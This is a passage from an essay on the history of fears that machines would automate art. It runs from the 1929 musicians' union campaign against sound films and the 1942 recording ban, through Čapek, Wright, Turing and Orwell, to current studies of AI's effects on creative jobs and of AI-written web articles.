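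*Charge That Sound Dehumanizes Music Is Answered by Industry* (1929), an article in the cinema owners' trade paper Exhibitors Herald-World, reported that the union's campaign used about 600 newspapers in 400 cities. Black Gate gives 617, including some in Canada. Leiter counts 798 newspapers and 24 magazines, which probably includes every publication the union used before the campaign ended.

The campaign's opening budget was $500,000. Leiter puts the final cost at nearly $1 million over two years, and Black Gate puts it at $1.1 million. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* gives a figure of $9 million in 2025 dollars, which matches the opening budget. The final cost would be nearer $20 million in the same dollars.

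In October 1929 the trade paper reported that 5,000 musicians had lost their jobs and that the number would soon reach 7,000. Weber told TIME that it was already 10,000. The trade paper's figure fits the table better, since theaters had lost about 3,000 jobs by 1929 and more than 8,000 by 1930. Weber's estimate was early, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics later counted 9,885 musicians displaced in two years. The union's own history says 22,000 lost their jobs, but that was the total number of theater musicians in 1926. An estimate of 35,000 that TIME had printed in May is more than 50 percent higher than that total.

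Early in 1930 the union founded a Music Defense League, which people joined by mailing in a coupon from a newspaper. In March it announced that 1,785,229 people had joined in sixty days. Membership eventually passed three million, about one American in forty.

Joining was free and carried no obligations. The union spent $1.1 million and received three million coupons, at about 37 cents each. The same money would have employed only 23 fifteen-player orchestras for a year. Black Gate suggests that the union would have done better to give $100 to each of the 5,000 unemployed musicians, but that was less than two weeks' pay.

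### Jobs, taste and soul

One advertisement, reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, admitted that "the Robot can make no music of himself". This inability is the main difference between canned music and generative AI. A sound film reproduced human musicians' performance of a human composer's piece, and could not vary it from one evening to the next.

The union was right about jobs, and right that the work would be concentrated among a few people. In 1930 it complained that 300 Hollywood musicians supplied the music for thousands of theaters. A newspaper quoted by Pessimists Archive reported that Los Angeles players were earning concert artists' wages for the first time in their lives. Songwriters prospered too. George and Ira Gershwin got $100,000 for their first sound picture. Membership of the projectionists' and stagehands' union grew by almost a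 third between 1926 and 1931, but theaters didn't fill the new projection jobs with musicians.

The claims about taste were much weaker. An advertisement reproduced in Gizmodo's *Robots vs. Musicians (1931)* predicted monotony in the theater, the corruption of taste and the destruction of art. Audiences in different towns did begin to hear identical performances. But a village that once had one pianist could now hear a full orchestra, and composers soon made film music an art of its own. The film industry's claims were no more reliable. Its spokesmen told the trade paper that sound films had raised sales of musical instruments to a record, shortly before the census showed the opposite.

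The third claim was that a recording has no soul, because music depends on the player's mood and on contact with the audience. The industry had a good reply: a violinist in a recording studio must be in some mood too, and the audience can hear it. The union therefore could not say that the player had felt nothing, but it could still say that a recorded player never responds to the people listening.

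Weber also predicted in March 1931 that "the public will tire of mechanical music", but it didn't. Although five of the six people a New York newspaper questioned said they would like the orchestras back, people kept buying tickets. Ticket sales are an imperfect test, because audiences may have come to hear actors speak and put up with the recorded music. The union suspected as much and complained that theaters were using the excitement over talking pictures to get rid of musicians.

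The campaign did not foresee generative AI's ability to make new music. It partly foresaw the form, since it described a machine that a business runs for profit and that depends on stored human performances. It also partly foresaw the social reaction and the effect on labor. Many people now say they object to machine music, as in 1930, but the union expected them to go further and refuse it. Illustrators' lost commissions resemble the early dismissals of musicians, but generative AI has not yet removed four fifths of the jobs in any artistic profession.

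### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

The advertisements did not bring back the orchestras. Leiter reports that pickets outside New York theaters in 1936 and 1937 won no permanent gains either. Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch, also sent neighborhood committees to ask theater managers for live music, but it reported "no concrete results".

James Petrillo, who led the Chicago branch and became national president in 1940, had argued more persuasively since 1929 that musicians differed from other workers replaced by machines because they made the recordings that replaced them. Unlike a weaver, who cannot stop a power loom by staying at home, an orchestra can prevent new recordings of itself by refusing to play.

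On August 1, 1942, the union's members stopped recording. They numbered roughly 136,000, according to Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022). In a Gallup poll, 73 percent of people wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo, and 12 percent did not. Record companies sold reissues and stockpiled recordings, and tried to make new ones without union players. Frank Sinatra recorded with a choir instead of an orchestra, according to Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*. The union also allowed harmonicas and ocarinas because it did not count them as instruments. A wartime shortage of shellac, which records were made of, gave the companies another reason to wait.

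Petrillo first stated his terms in February 1943. He asked for a fee on every record, payable to a union fund. Decca agreed that September and could then record nearly all the new songs, while its larger rivals Columbia and RCA Victor could not. The violinist Jascha Heifetz left RCA Victor for Decca. Petrillo refused President Roosevelt's request to end the strike. In November 1944, 27 months into the strike, Columbia and RCA Victor gave in.

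The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, or from 0.7 to 2.5 percent of the price. None of it went to the musicians on the record. The fund hired other union members, at normal rates, to give free public concerts, so record sales helped pay for the kind of work that records had displaced. Congress outlawed this arrangement in 1947, and after a second recording ban in 1948 an independent trust took over the money. The union says the fund was once the world's largest single employer of live musicians.

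The profession as a whole survived. Union membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934, then rose to 232,000 by 1948. The end of Prohibition in 1933 helped by reopening bars and nightclubs, and a federal relief program employed 12,300 union members at its peak. But membership is a poor measure of income, because someone who plays one wedding a month can hold a union card. The theater jobs had been the steadiest in the business, and no equally steady work replaced them.

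A strike like Petrillo's would be much less effective against generative AI. In 1942 a record company needed musicians in the studio to make new hits, but a model trained on its old recordings can keep producing new songs without further recording sessions. Musicians can still withhold new styles and their own cooperation, but their main source of power now is the copyright in their existing recordings, and record companies own much of it.

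There is no count of musicians' losses from AI comparable to the theater figures. A 2024 study for CISAC, which represents the societies that collect royalties, projected that AI could put 24 percent of music creators' income at risk by 2028. The forecast comes from an interested party and concerns royalties rather than wages.

### A sonnet because of emotions felt

The idea that art needs a maker with feelings returned in 1949, this time applied to computers. On June 9, Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) quotes its best-known passage, in which Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it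 had written it. He thought a machine could easily signal pleasure or grief, but not feel them.

The mathematician Alan Turing, who worked with the university's new computer, replied in *The Times* two days later. He doubted that one could draw the line at sonnets, but thought the comparison a little unfair because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another ..." (*Newspaper articles about AI in The Times in 1949*). He also said the research would show how far a machine could think for itself. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* says this was in no way the laboratory's official purpose.

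Turing (1950) gave a more serious reply in the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test. He argued that if the only proof of feeling is to have the feeling oneself, nobody can be sure that other people feel anything. In practice, people talk to one another and give each other the benefit of the doubt. Turing suggested doing the same with a machine by questioning it about its sonnet. In his invented example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan.

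Large language models can now hold conversations of this kind about poems they have just written. Jefferson would not have been persuaded, because he had already considered a machine that shows signs of feeling without having any. Turing's reply works against someone who demands impossible proof, but it doesn't show that good answers are enough. A model trained on a vast number of conversations about poetry could give them for reasons unrelated to feeling.

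Jefferson and the union were also discussing different questions. Jefferson's was whether a machine has a mind, and he could have admired a machine's sonnet while denying that the machine understood it. The union's was whether the audience gets anything of value. Its argument depends on the premises that the worth of music comes from what a musician feels and that canned music involves no such feeling. The argument is reasonable, but the second premise was false in 1929, because people had played everything on the soundtrack. That premise is much more plausible for a song by Suno, although people made the recordings used in training, and a user may feel something about the lyrics.

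The first premise is still open to doubt, because listeners often can't tell AI music from human music without labels. So if the maker's feelings matter, they must matter because the audience knows about them, much as people value a letter because they know who wrote it.

### When only the label changes

Psychologists can measure how much this knowledge matters by showing people identical works with different labels. The change in ratings is called the disclosure effect. Bellaiche and colleagues, in *Humans versus AI* (2023), used only AI-generated paintings and randomly labeled each as human-created or AI-created. In two experiments with about 150 people each, paintings labeled human-created received higher ratings for liking, beauty, profundity and worth.

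Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of tests, sixteen experiments on writing with about 27,000 people, between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by about 6 percent on average, which would take a story from 5 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. The researchers' attempts to remove the penalty mostly failed. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, GPT-4's plot ideas raised writers' novelty ratings by 8 percent. The two studies measured different things, but a writer might reasonably conclude that using AI and admitting it would do little harm to a story's ratings.

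In music, the effect of believing that AI made a work depends on the style. In *AI Composer Bias* (2023), Shank and colleagues told some listeners that a person had composed an excerpt and told others that AI had. Listeners liked classical music less when they believed AI had composed it, but the label made no difference for electronic music. Shank and colleagues suggested that electronic music already sounds like something a machine might make. If that explains the difference, objections to AI may fade as people get used to it in more styles.

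People could sign the union's coupons without giving anything up, and the same is true of rating a story. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College therefore asked more than 600 people to give up some of their payment or time to finish reading one. Everyone read the beginning of a story written by ChatGPT, and half were told that the author was human. Those who knew that AI had written it judged the story less authentic and more predictable, but they gave up as much payment and time as the others to read the ending. About two in five participants later said that they would have paid less for a story by AI, although the group that knew had not paid less.

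Sales and streaming figures give mixed evidence on whether listeners will refuse AI music. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s chart for country downloads, but that took only about 3,000 sales. The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025, before the project acknowledged using AI, and much of that audience came from the publicity about whether the band existed. On Deezer, AI tracks still get very few plays, partly because the service doesn't recommend them. None of this is a fair test of refusal, because many listeners don't know what they are hearing, whereas cinema audiences in 1929 knew that the orchestra had gone.

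The experiments make a general boycott unlikely. A 6 percent penalty matters when two works are otherwise equal, for instance to a judge choosing between finalists, but it won't protect a composer of background music whose competitor charges a tenth of the price.

### Strikes, licences and labels since 2023

Today's unions rely more on contracts than on advertisements. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118, with AI among the main issues for both. The writers' agreement bars studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it, and requires them to disclose when material they give writers came from AI. The actors' agreement requires consent and payment for digital copies of a performer. The musicians' federation won AI protections and its first streaming-based payments in its 2024 contract with the studios. Video-game performers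 struck over AI from July 2024 until June 2025.

These agreements mainly help the people studios still hire. A studio that needs four writers where it once needed eight can comply fully and save half of the wages. Petrillo instead accepted the machine and, through his fund, taxed each copy for the benefit of the people it had displaced. The writers' and actors' contracts both expired in mid-2026, and before that year's talks the actors' union discussed a similar fee, which studios would pay it for each synthetic performer. The proposal became known as the "Tilly tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood.

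In music, record companies have done most of the bargaining. Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno in November. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in the autumn of 2026. The licences in such deals pay whoever owns the recordings and songs. A session violinist who took a flat fee in 1998 owns neither, and is in much the same position as the players Congress left out in 1909.

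Labels are closest to what Weber wanted, because they let the audience decide. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began certifying books as "Human Authored", though it relies largely on the author's word. In January 2026 the music store Bandcamp banned music made wholly or substantially by AI. Deezer has let subscribers filter out AI tracks since October 2026. People who signed the union's coupon in 1930 had less choice, because many towns had no theater with an orchestra left.

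## The belief that art would be automated last, 1920 to 1929

The musicians' union told the public that a robot could not make music of its own. Some writers of the same decade assumed a similar limit even when they imagined machines doing nearly everything else. In a Czech play of 1920, artificial workers lay bricks, keep accounts and type business letters, but none plays an instrument. In an English story of 1929, machines have replaced almost all humans, and the last man alive has a job drawing pictures.

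### Why Čapek's robots have no music

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word *robot*. Its robots look human and are made from artificial flesh in a factory on a remote island. In the English version (1923), the general manager, Harry Domin, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, how they were invented. Old Rossum, a physiologist, tried to copy a man in every detail, and after ten years he had one that lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, asked what a worker could do without. Domin says that a man feels happy, plays the piano and likes going for a walk, but that none of this helps him to weave or count. "A working machine must not play the piano," he explains, just as a gasoline motor must not have tassels.

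Young Rossum therefore left art out to save money, and nobody in the scene says it would have been too difficult. The managers miss art. When Helena mistakes them for robots and offers them the help of her Humanity League, they ask whether she means a theatre or an orchestra. They also make her lunch themselves, because the robots who normally cook have "no taste".

Domin is a salesman whose robots later destroy mankind, so his opinions aren't necessarily Čapek's. The wording isn't entirely Čapek's either. According to an online guide also titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the translator Paul Selver changed the play quite a bit, merging two robots into one and softening the ending.

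The piano was an odd example. In the early 1920s more than half the pianos that American factories made were player pianos, which people bought because the machine could play. Young Rossum's reasoning works for a factory owner who wants cloth, but somebody who sells music has the same reason to want cheap labor. Domin's colleague Busman says that a robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included, and that any factory that doesn't buy robots will fail, an argument that applies to publishers too.

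The robot's hourly wage of three-quarters of a cent in 1923 is worth about 14 cents today. In October 2024 Google charged 15 cents for a million tokens (short pieces of text) from Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small language model. At that price, the robot's hourly wage would have bought about 700,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

### The last man in "Automata"

S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" appeared in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in September 1929. Williams, reviewing an anthology that reprints it, reports the editor's view that Wright was Britain's leading science-fiction writer between the wars, but says he had never heard of Wright. In the first of the story's three parts, a scientist warns a learned society that machines will take over from people. In the second, set some generations later, human children are rare and have nothing to do when they grow up.

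The third part is about a man who is drawing. Glenn explains that this is one of the few tasks machines can't perform, because it requires imagination. The man doesn't finish the assignment properly, and the machines condemn him to death. Glenn calls him one of the last humans, but in the story he is "the last man living", though he does not know it.

Wright describes the earlier replacements. The steam plough and the car replaced the horse. The industrial worker disappeared "before the pressure of economic law" and the domestic servant because of fashion. Ships then sailed without crews, and "where the helmsman had gone the chauffeur had very quickly followed". *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes another passage, in which people of the early twentieth century stand in silent adoration around machines that have produced "a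 newspaper or a needle". Wright was evidently thinking of how a newspaper is printed, not how it is written.

### The expected order

Together these works suggest that machines would take over physical labor first, then clerical work, and art last or never, though neither work contains the whole sequence. In *R.U.R.* the bricklayers and the officials in the counting house are already robots when the play begins, and only the managers are human. Wright mostly lists people who move or carry things. The two works also give different reasons why art would remain. Čapek's engineer saw no profit in a musical robot, while Wright's machines need drawings and can't make them.

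Many people believed that machines would take over manual labour first. Black Gate's *A Whole World of Metal Men?* describes a professor's forecast of specialised robots with many arms, the simplest of which would push buttons and run elevators. It adds that dozens of writers expected metal bodies to replace human ones easily. Hardly any of them considered that elevators might stop needing operators.

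Some people imagined art and entertainment being automated too, as with Zamyatin's music machine and Webster's dynamos. The SF Encyclopedia describes a 1930 story by Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt in which people of the future live encased in silver wires that supply all their experiences artificially.

On the four questions, both Čapek and Wright missed the capability, the form and the social reaction, since neither imagined a machine artist. Čapek also missed the effect on artists' labor. His managers promise that nobody will have to work and that everyone will live "only to perfect himself", which would leave people time to play music. Wright partly foresaw the effect on labor. He was wrong to make the artist the last to lose his job, but his artist works on a machine's orders and suffers for an unfinished drawing. His situation is a grim version of that of illustrators who now correct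 pictures made by a client's software.

### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published a more careful version of the order in *The Future of Employment*. They estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations and concluded that 47 percent of the country's jobs were at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

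For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked a group of machine-learning researchers about 70 occupations and labelled each one as automatable or not. They then took nine ratings from a government database of job requirements. Three concerned perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces. Two concerned creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts. The other four concerned social intelligence, such as negotiating and caring for people. A statistical model was fitted to the ratings and labels, then used to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study. Its estimate of 4 percent for writers therefore depended on what experts believed in 2013, and the model could not correct them if they were wrong about creative work in general.

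Frey and Osborne had good reason to treat creativity as an obstacle to automation. They accepted that a computer could produce novelty by combining familiar ideas. But to make it produce something valuable, a programmer would have to define value clearly enough to put it into a program, and people disagree about what is valuable. Developers of generative models avoided this problem by training the models on examples and people's preferences.

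The table sets some of the 2013 probabilities beside the growth in jobs that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | Projected change in US jobs, 2024 to 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 4% | +4% |
| Graphic designers | 8% | +2% |
| Electricians | 15% | +9% |
| Plumbers | 35% | +4% |
| Roofers | 90% | +6% |

The Bureau expected overall employment to grow by about 3 percent. It thought roofers, whose work Frey and Osborne had considered almost certainly automatable, had better prospects than graphic designers. But it did not project a collapse in writing jobs, and it put writers level with plumbers. These projections are also forecasts, and the Bureau tends to assume that technology will change jobs gradually.

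### What happened to the order

Measures of exposure, or how much of a job's work a language model could do or help with, have almost reversed the old ranking. *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, classified 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot by the kind of work involved and how well the chatbot did it. Writers and authors scored 0.45, among the highest of all occupations, while roofers, dishwashers and cement finishers scored close to zero. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compared the tasks in each job with what people were using its models for. Programmers had the highest exposure, at about 75 percent. Roughly three in ten workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had none.

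A high score doesn't mean that the job is disappearing, and employment is a better test of that. A novelist who asks a chatbot to check a date adds to the score for writers without losing any work. Roofers were bound to score low because the measure is based on chatbots, which can't do physical work.

The clearest losses are in freelance work, where clients can stop hiring at short notice. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied job advertisements on a large freelancing website. In the eight months after ChatGPT appeared, advertisements for work that a language model could do fell by 21 percent compared with advertisements for work it couldn't easily do. Advertisements for writing fell most, by about 30 percent. After image generators became available, those for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 percent. The comparison jobs included video and audio editing but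 not manual trades such as plumbing, so the study can't test the old belief that manual work would be automated before art.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones. The study's main examples are software developers and customer-service staff, not artists. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and more young people worked as health aides, a physical job.

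Other figures are less alarming. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, though it saw signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for those jobs. Well before generative AI had any large effect on total employment, it had become good at writing and drawing.

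The prediction that machines would take over manual work before art held for much of the twentieth century. About 41 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent did in 2000, so it was sensible for Wright to start with the steam plough. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories worldwide were using about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024. Machines have also begun to replace drivers, such as Wright's chauffeur. In 2025 the American company Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in driverless taxis.

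People who expected machines to take over physical work before art were wrong to treat physical work as one thing. Machines took over repetitive movement in places that engineers could arrange to suit them. Player piano manufacturers, for example, put the mechanism inside the piano, so nobody had to build a mechanical hand. But a roofer works on a different house every week, and nobody redesigns each house to suit a robot.

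Robots for less orderly places are improving, but in 2025 they were still slow or limited to a few tasks. A humanoid robot from the company Figure spent eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal, all for the same welding job. The company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, in October 2025. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, a company employee controlled it remotely, and it took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. The robots in Čapek's play cost $150 each, or about $2,800 in today's money, and work without a remote operator.

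### Why physical work lagged

In 1960 the American economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that people would keep their advantage longest in jobs that involve rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers found it easier to match adults on intelligence tests than to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us and we underestimate how difficult they are. Abstract thought is recent, so we aren't very good at it and it feels hard.

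Moravec's argument explains why movement is difficult, but not why machines learned to draw before they learned to lay tiles, since drawing isn't an abstract puzzle like chess. Machines seem to have learned to draw first mainly because people had already put their pictures and writing online. LAION-5B, a collection used in developing Stable Diffusion, listed 5.85 billion images with captions. Nobody had a comparable record of hands at work. In 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled their recordings of robots performing tasks, and the total was about a million.

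The gap for language is even larger. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That November, the start-up Generalist AI announced that it had collected 270,000 hours of data on handling objects. That is 31 years, or about one three-thousandth as much. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels don't teach the same amount, and robots can also learn something from ordinary videos. But a video of a roofer doesn't record how hard he pressed, or any other signal from the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand.

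Mistakes also do less harm in art. If an image generator makes a usable picture only half the time, someone who asks for four has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.5⁴) and can delete the others. If a robot has to complete fifty steps in a row to repair a roof, and gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it will finish without an error only about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To reach 95 percent, it would need to get 999 steps in 1,000 right. It could correct some errors, but a dropped tile may break or hit somebody.

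Once a model can draw, its developers can offer it to millions of people within days. A company with an excellent robot roofer would still have to manufacture each one, deliver it and replace its worn-out joints, which costs more than copying a file. This would slow the spread of robots even if engineers solved every problem of skill tomorrow. Because this is part of the reason roofers are still working, the order in which jobs are being automated is weaker evidence of their difficulty than it looks.

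### Whether only routine art has fallen

Defenders of the old prediction can reply that imaginative work may still be automated last. Most people who write or draw for a living spend little time on original work. They produce product descriptions, stock pictures and background music, for which customers want something competent and familiar. If generative AI has taken over that work without replacing the most inventive novelists and painters, Frey and Osborne's mistake would have been to assume that a writer's job is mostly original work. They defended a similar view in a reappraisal ten years later, arguing that generative models recombine what already exists and do less well when the aim is something really new.

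The fall in freelance advertisements fits this reply, since few people commission an experimental novel on a freelancing website. So do the experiments in which different people's AI-assisted stories came out alike. But *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment*, by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, offers evidence against it. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers on Upwork who offered writing and similar services got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. A record of excellent work did not protect them, and the best freelancers may even have lost more than the rest. Clients' ratings measure reliability as well as talent, though, so this isn't quite a test of originality.

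The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute. In 2013 most people would have agreed that writing a decent sonnet took imagination. If everyone calls a task routine as soon as a machine can do it, imagination is safe from automation by definition. A fair test would have to define *original* in advance.

Researchers could test this reply with a few hundred working artists. Experts would first rate the artists' anonymous portfolios for originality. Researchers would then track the artists' commissions and fees for five years, comparing those who were equally well known at the start, because fame protects an income whether or not the work is original. If the reply is right, the artists with the most original portfolios should keep their income while the others lose theirs.

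Income alone wouldn't settle the matter, since buyers may stay loyal to an original artist simply because they prefer a human. A second test, independent of the market, would give artists and models the same open brief and have experts choose the most original work without knowing who made it. The judges would need to compare the entries with a large body of earlier art, or a model could win by reviving a style they had forgotten. A stricter test would be whether human artists begin to imitate a style that first appeared in a machine's work. Painters copied Cézanne because he had found something they wanted to use. If they start to copy a model's style that no person asked it for, it will be hard to argue that machines have taken only the routine part of art.

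## Orwell's novel-writing machines, 1946 to 1949

George Orwell thought machines might take over popular fiction, partly because the people who wrote it already worked like machines. He raised the possibility in "The Prevention of Literature", a 1946 essay on the threat that totalitarian governments pose to writers (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019). Near the end, he suggests that under such a government film and radio might replace novels completely, or low-grade sensational fiction might survive, produced on a kind of conveyor belt. He adds that it "would probably not be beyond human ingenuity to write books by machinery".

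Orwell gives the idea one sentence and spends the rest of the passage on people. Disney's artists work in teams and suppress their own styles. Tired hacks write radio features on assigned subjects, and producers and censors then chop the scripts into shape. For the cheapest magazines, literary schools sell ready-made plots at a few shillings each, plot formulas, and packs of cards to shuffle and deal. These products closely resemble *Plotto* and the *Plot Genie*, so Orwell was partly describing machines that writers could already buy.

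Orwell expected a totalitarian state to extend this system. Bureaucrats would plan each book in outline, and it would pass through so many hands that it would be no more individual than a Ford car. The books would be rubbish, but anything better would endanger the state.

Orwell also argued that verse could survive under tyranny more easily than prose. He wrote that groups can compose a ballad and that the thought in a poem is always simple, whereas a serious prose writer has to work alone and think freely. His next novel keeps this distinction, since its machines write songs without help but people have to finish the novels.

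### The Fiction Department

In *1984*, published three years after the essay, Orwell (1949) described such a system in operation. The Ministry of Truth supplies the superstate of Oceania with newspapers, films, textbooks, plays and novels, and separate departments make simpler versions for the proles, the poor majority. Julia, the heroine, works in the Fiction Department. A Planning Committee issues a general directive for each novel, the novel-writing machines produce it, and a Rewrite Squad touches it up. Julia runs and services a large electric motor, and the hero, Winston Smith, has seen her with oily hands and a spanner. She enjoys the job but doesn't care for reading, and sees books as "just a commodity that had to be produced, like jam or bootlaces".

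Julia once spent a year working on the "kaleidoscopes" in Pornosec, the section that makes cheap pornography for the proles. Young men buy its booklets furtively, believing them to be illegal. The booklets have only six plots, she says, "but they swap them round a bit". A real kaleidoscope makes new patterns by rearranging the same pieces of coloured glass, so Orwell seems to have had a combinatorial machine in mind, though he doesn't describe it further.

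Another kind of kaleidoscope, the versificator, composes the words of sentimental songs "without any human intervention whatever". Orwell had reviewed Zamyatin's *We* in January 1946, so he knew about the musicometer, and the two machines aren't independent predictions. But the versificator's songs reach the public differently. Winston looks out of a window and sees a large woman hanging up nappies and singing about a hopeless fancy that has stolen her heart. London has been hearing the tune for weeks. The words are "dreadful rubbish", but she sings so tunefully that the result is almost pleasant.

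Winston's work is much less mechanical. He forges old newspaper articles by dictating them to a machine that types. When he needs a hero for one of them, he invents Comrade Ogilvy, who refused all toys except a drum, a sub-machine gun and a model helicopter. He suspects that as many as a dozen colleagues are writing rival versions, from which some official will choose. The Ministry also has studios for faking photographs and teams of actors who can imitate voices. Orwell imagined machines producing love songs and pornography, but he had skilled people do the forging. Today one person with generative models can give an invented person like Ogilvy a life story, a face and a voice in a few minutes, and ask for a dozen versions of each.

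The essay and the novel make four predictions that can be compared with what happened later. Machines will make cheap work for a mass public, a central authority will control it, people will stay on as editors and repairers, and the audience won't mind.

### Half of new web articles

The first prediction is easiest to test on the web, where researchers can collect articles in bulk. Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies get noticed by search engines and chatbots, has published two estimates of how many of these articles were written mainly by AI. The first, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, reported that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. Its replacement, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, uses newer data and a better method.

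For the newer study, researchers randomly sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each article had at least 100 words and a date between January 2020 and March 2026. The researchers classified every article with three AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a text came from a language model, and averaged the results.

| Period | Share of new articles written mainly by AI |
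|---|---|
| 12 months after ChatGPT's release | 35.9% |
| 24 months after (November 2024) | 48% |
| January to March 2025 | 49.6% |
| October to December 2025 | 50.9% |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9% |

Graphite measured false alarms by running the detectors on articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written. The single detector in the first study wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of them, and the three newer ones flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent. The first detector also missed 0.6 percent of AI articles, so if the true share of AI articles was *s*, it would report 0.994*s* + 0.042(1 − *s*). That comes to 50 percent when the true share is 48 percent, the newer study's figure for November 2024. AI articles may therefore not have overtaken human ones that month.

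Detectors also miss some AI text, especially if someone has tried to disguise it. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors on passages by three recent models. The detectors caught almost everything the models wrote from a basic prompt, but missed 10 to 18 percent of what they wrote when given five passages by a particular author to imitate. They missed only 1 to 5 percent of the imitation fiction, but 24 to 29 percent of the scientific writing.

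If detectors had missed AI articles on the web at the higher rates, between 10 and 18 percent, the true share in early 2026 would have been about 55 to 60 percent. That is probably too high, because people who publish thousands of articles have little reason to imitate a particular author. But the true share could still have grown somewhat since early 2025, even though the measured share stayed flat, if publishers have moved to models and methods that detectors handle less well. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had edited.

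Other errors would push the figure the other way. Many paywalled sites block Common Crawl, as Futurism points out, and people probably write most of what those sites publish. In *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?*, GPTZero, one of the detector companies, describes itself as Graphite's partner in the newer study. It has an interest in the public believing that detectors work. Even so, "about half" is a reasonable estimate for this kind of article. It is far below the 90 percent of online content that a 2022 Europol report expected to be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

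Articles can be published without being read. Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* reports that people wrote 86 percent of the articles that ranked high in Google and 82 percent of those that chatbots cited. Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing their output of AI articles because so few of the articles did well in searches. Deezer's figures show the same gap in music between what people upload and what they play.

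### What readers choose when nobody tells them

Orwell had some evidence that the public wouldn't mind. His 1944 newspaper column, quoted in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), described an experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names. Some students praised verse by Alfred Noyes that Orwell called bombast, and one felt only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell concluded that many people who think they love poetry have no more notion of which poems are good "than a dog has of arithmetic".

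Eighty years later, Porter and Machery ran a similar test on ChatGPT's poems in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Each of 1,634 people saw ten poems, five by a famous poet such as Walt Whitman or Sylvia Plath and five that ChatGPT wrote when asked to imitate that poet. They guessed the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on a seven-point scale, and the AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality. People rated a poem 0.8 points lower when told that AI wrote it than when told that a person did.

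Davis, a computer scientist, read all the poems and thought ChatGPT's were staggeringly banal. He also found that he could classify about 88 percent of the poems correctly with a simple rule, which is to call a poem AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. So the title of the study is wrong if it means nobody could tell the poems apart. The participants could have done so, but 90 percent of them read poetry a few times a year at most, and they didn't know what to look for.

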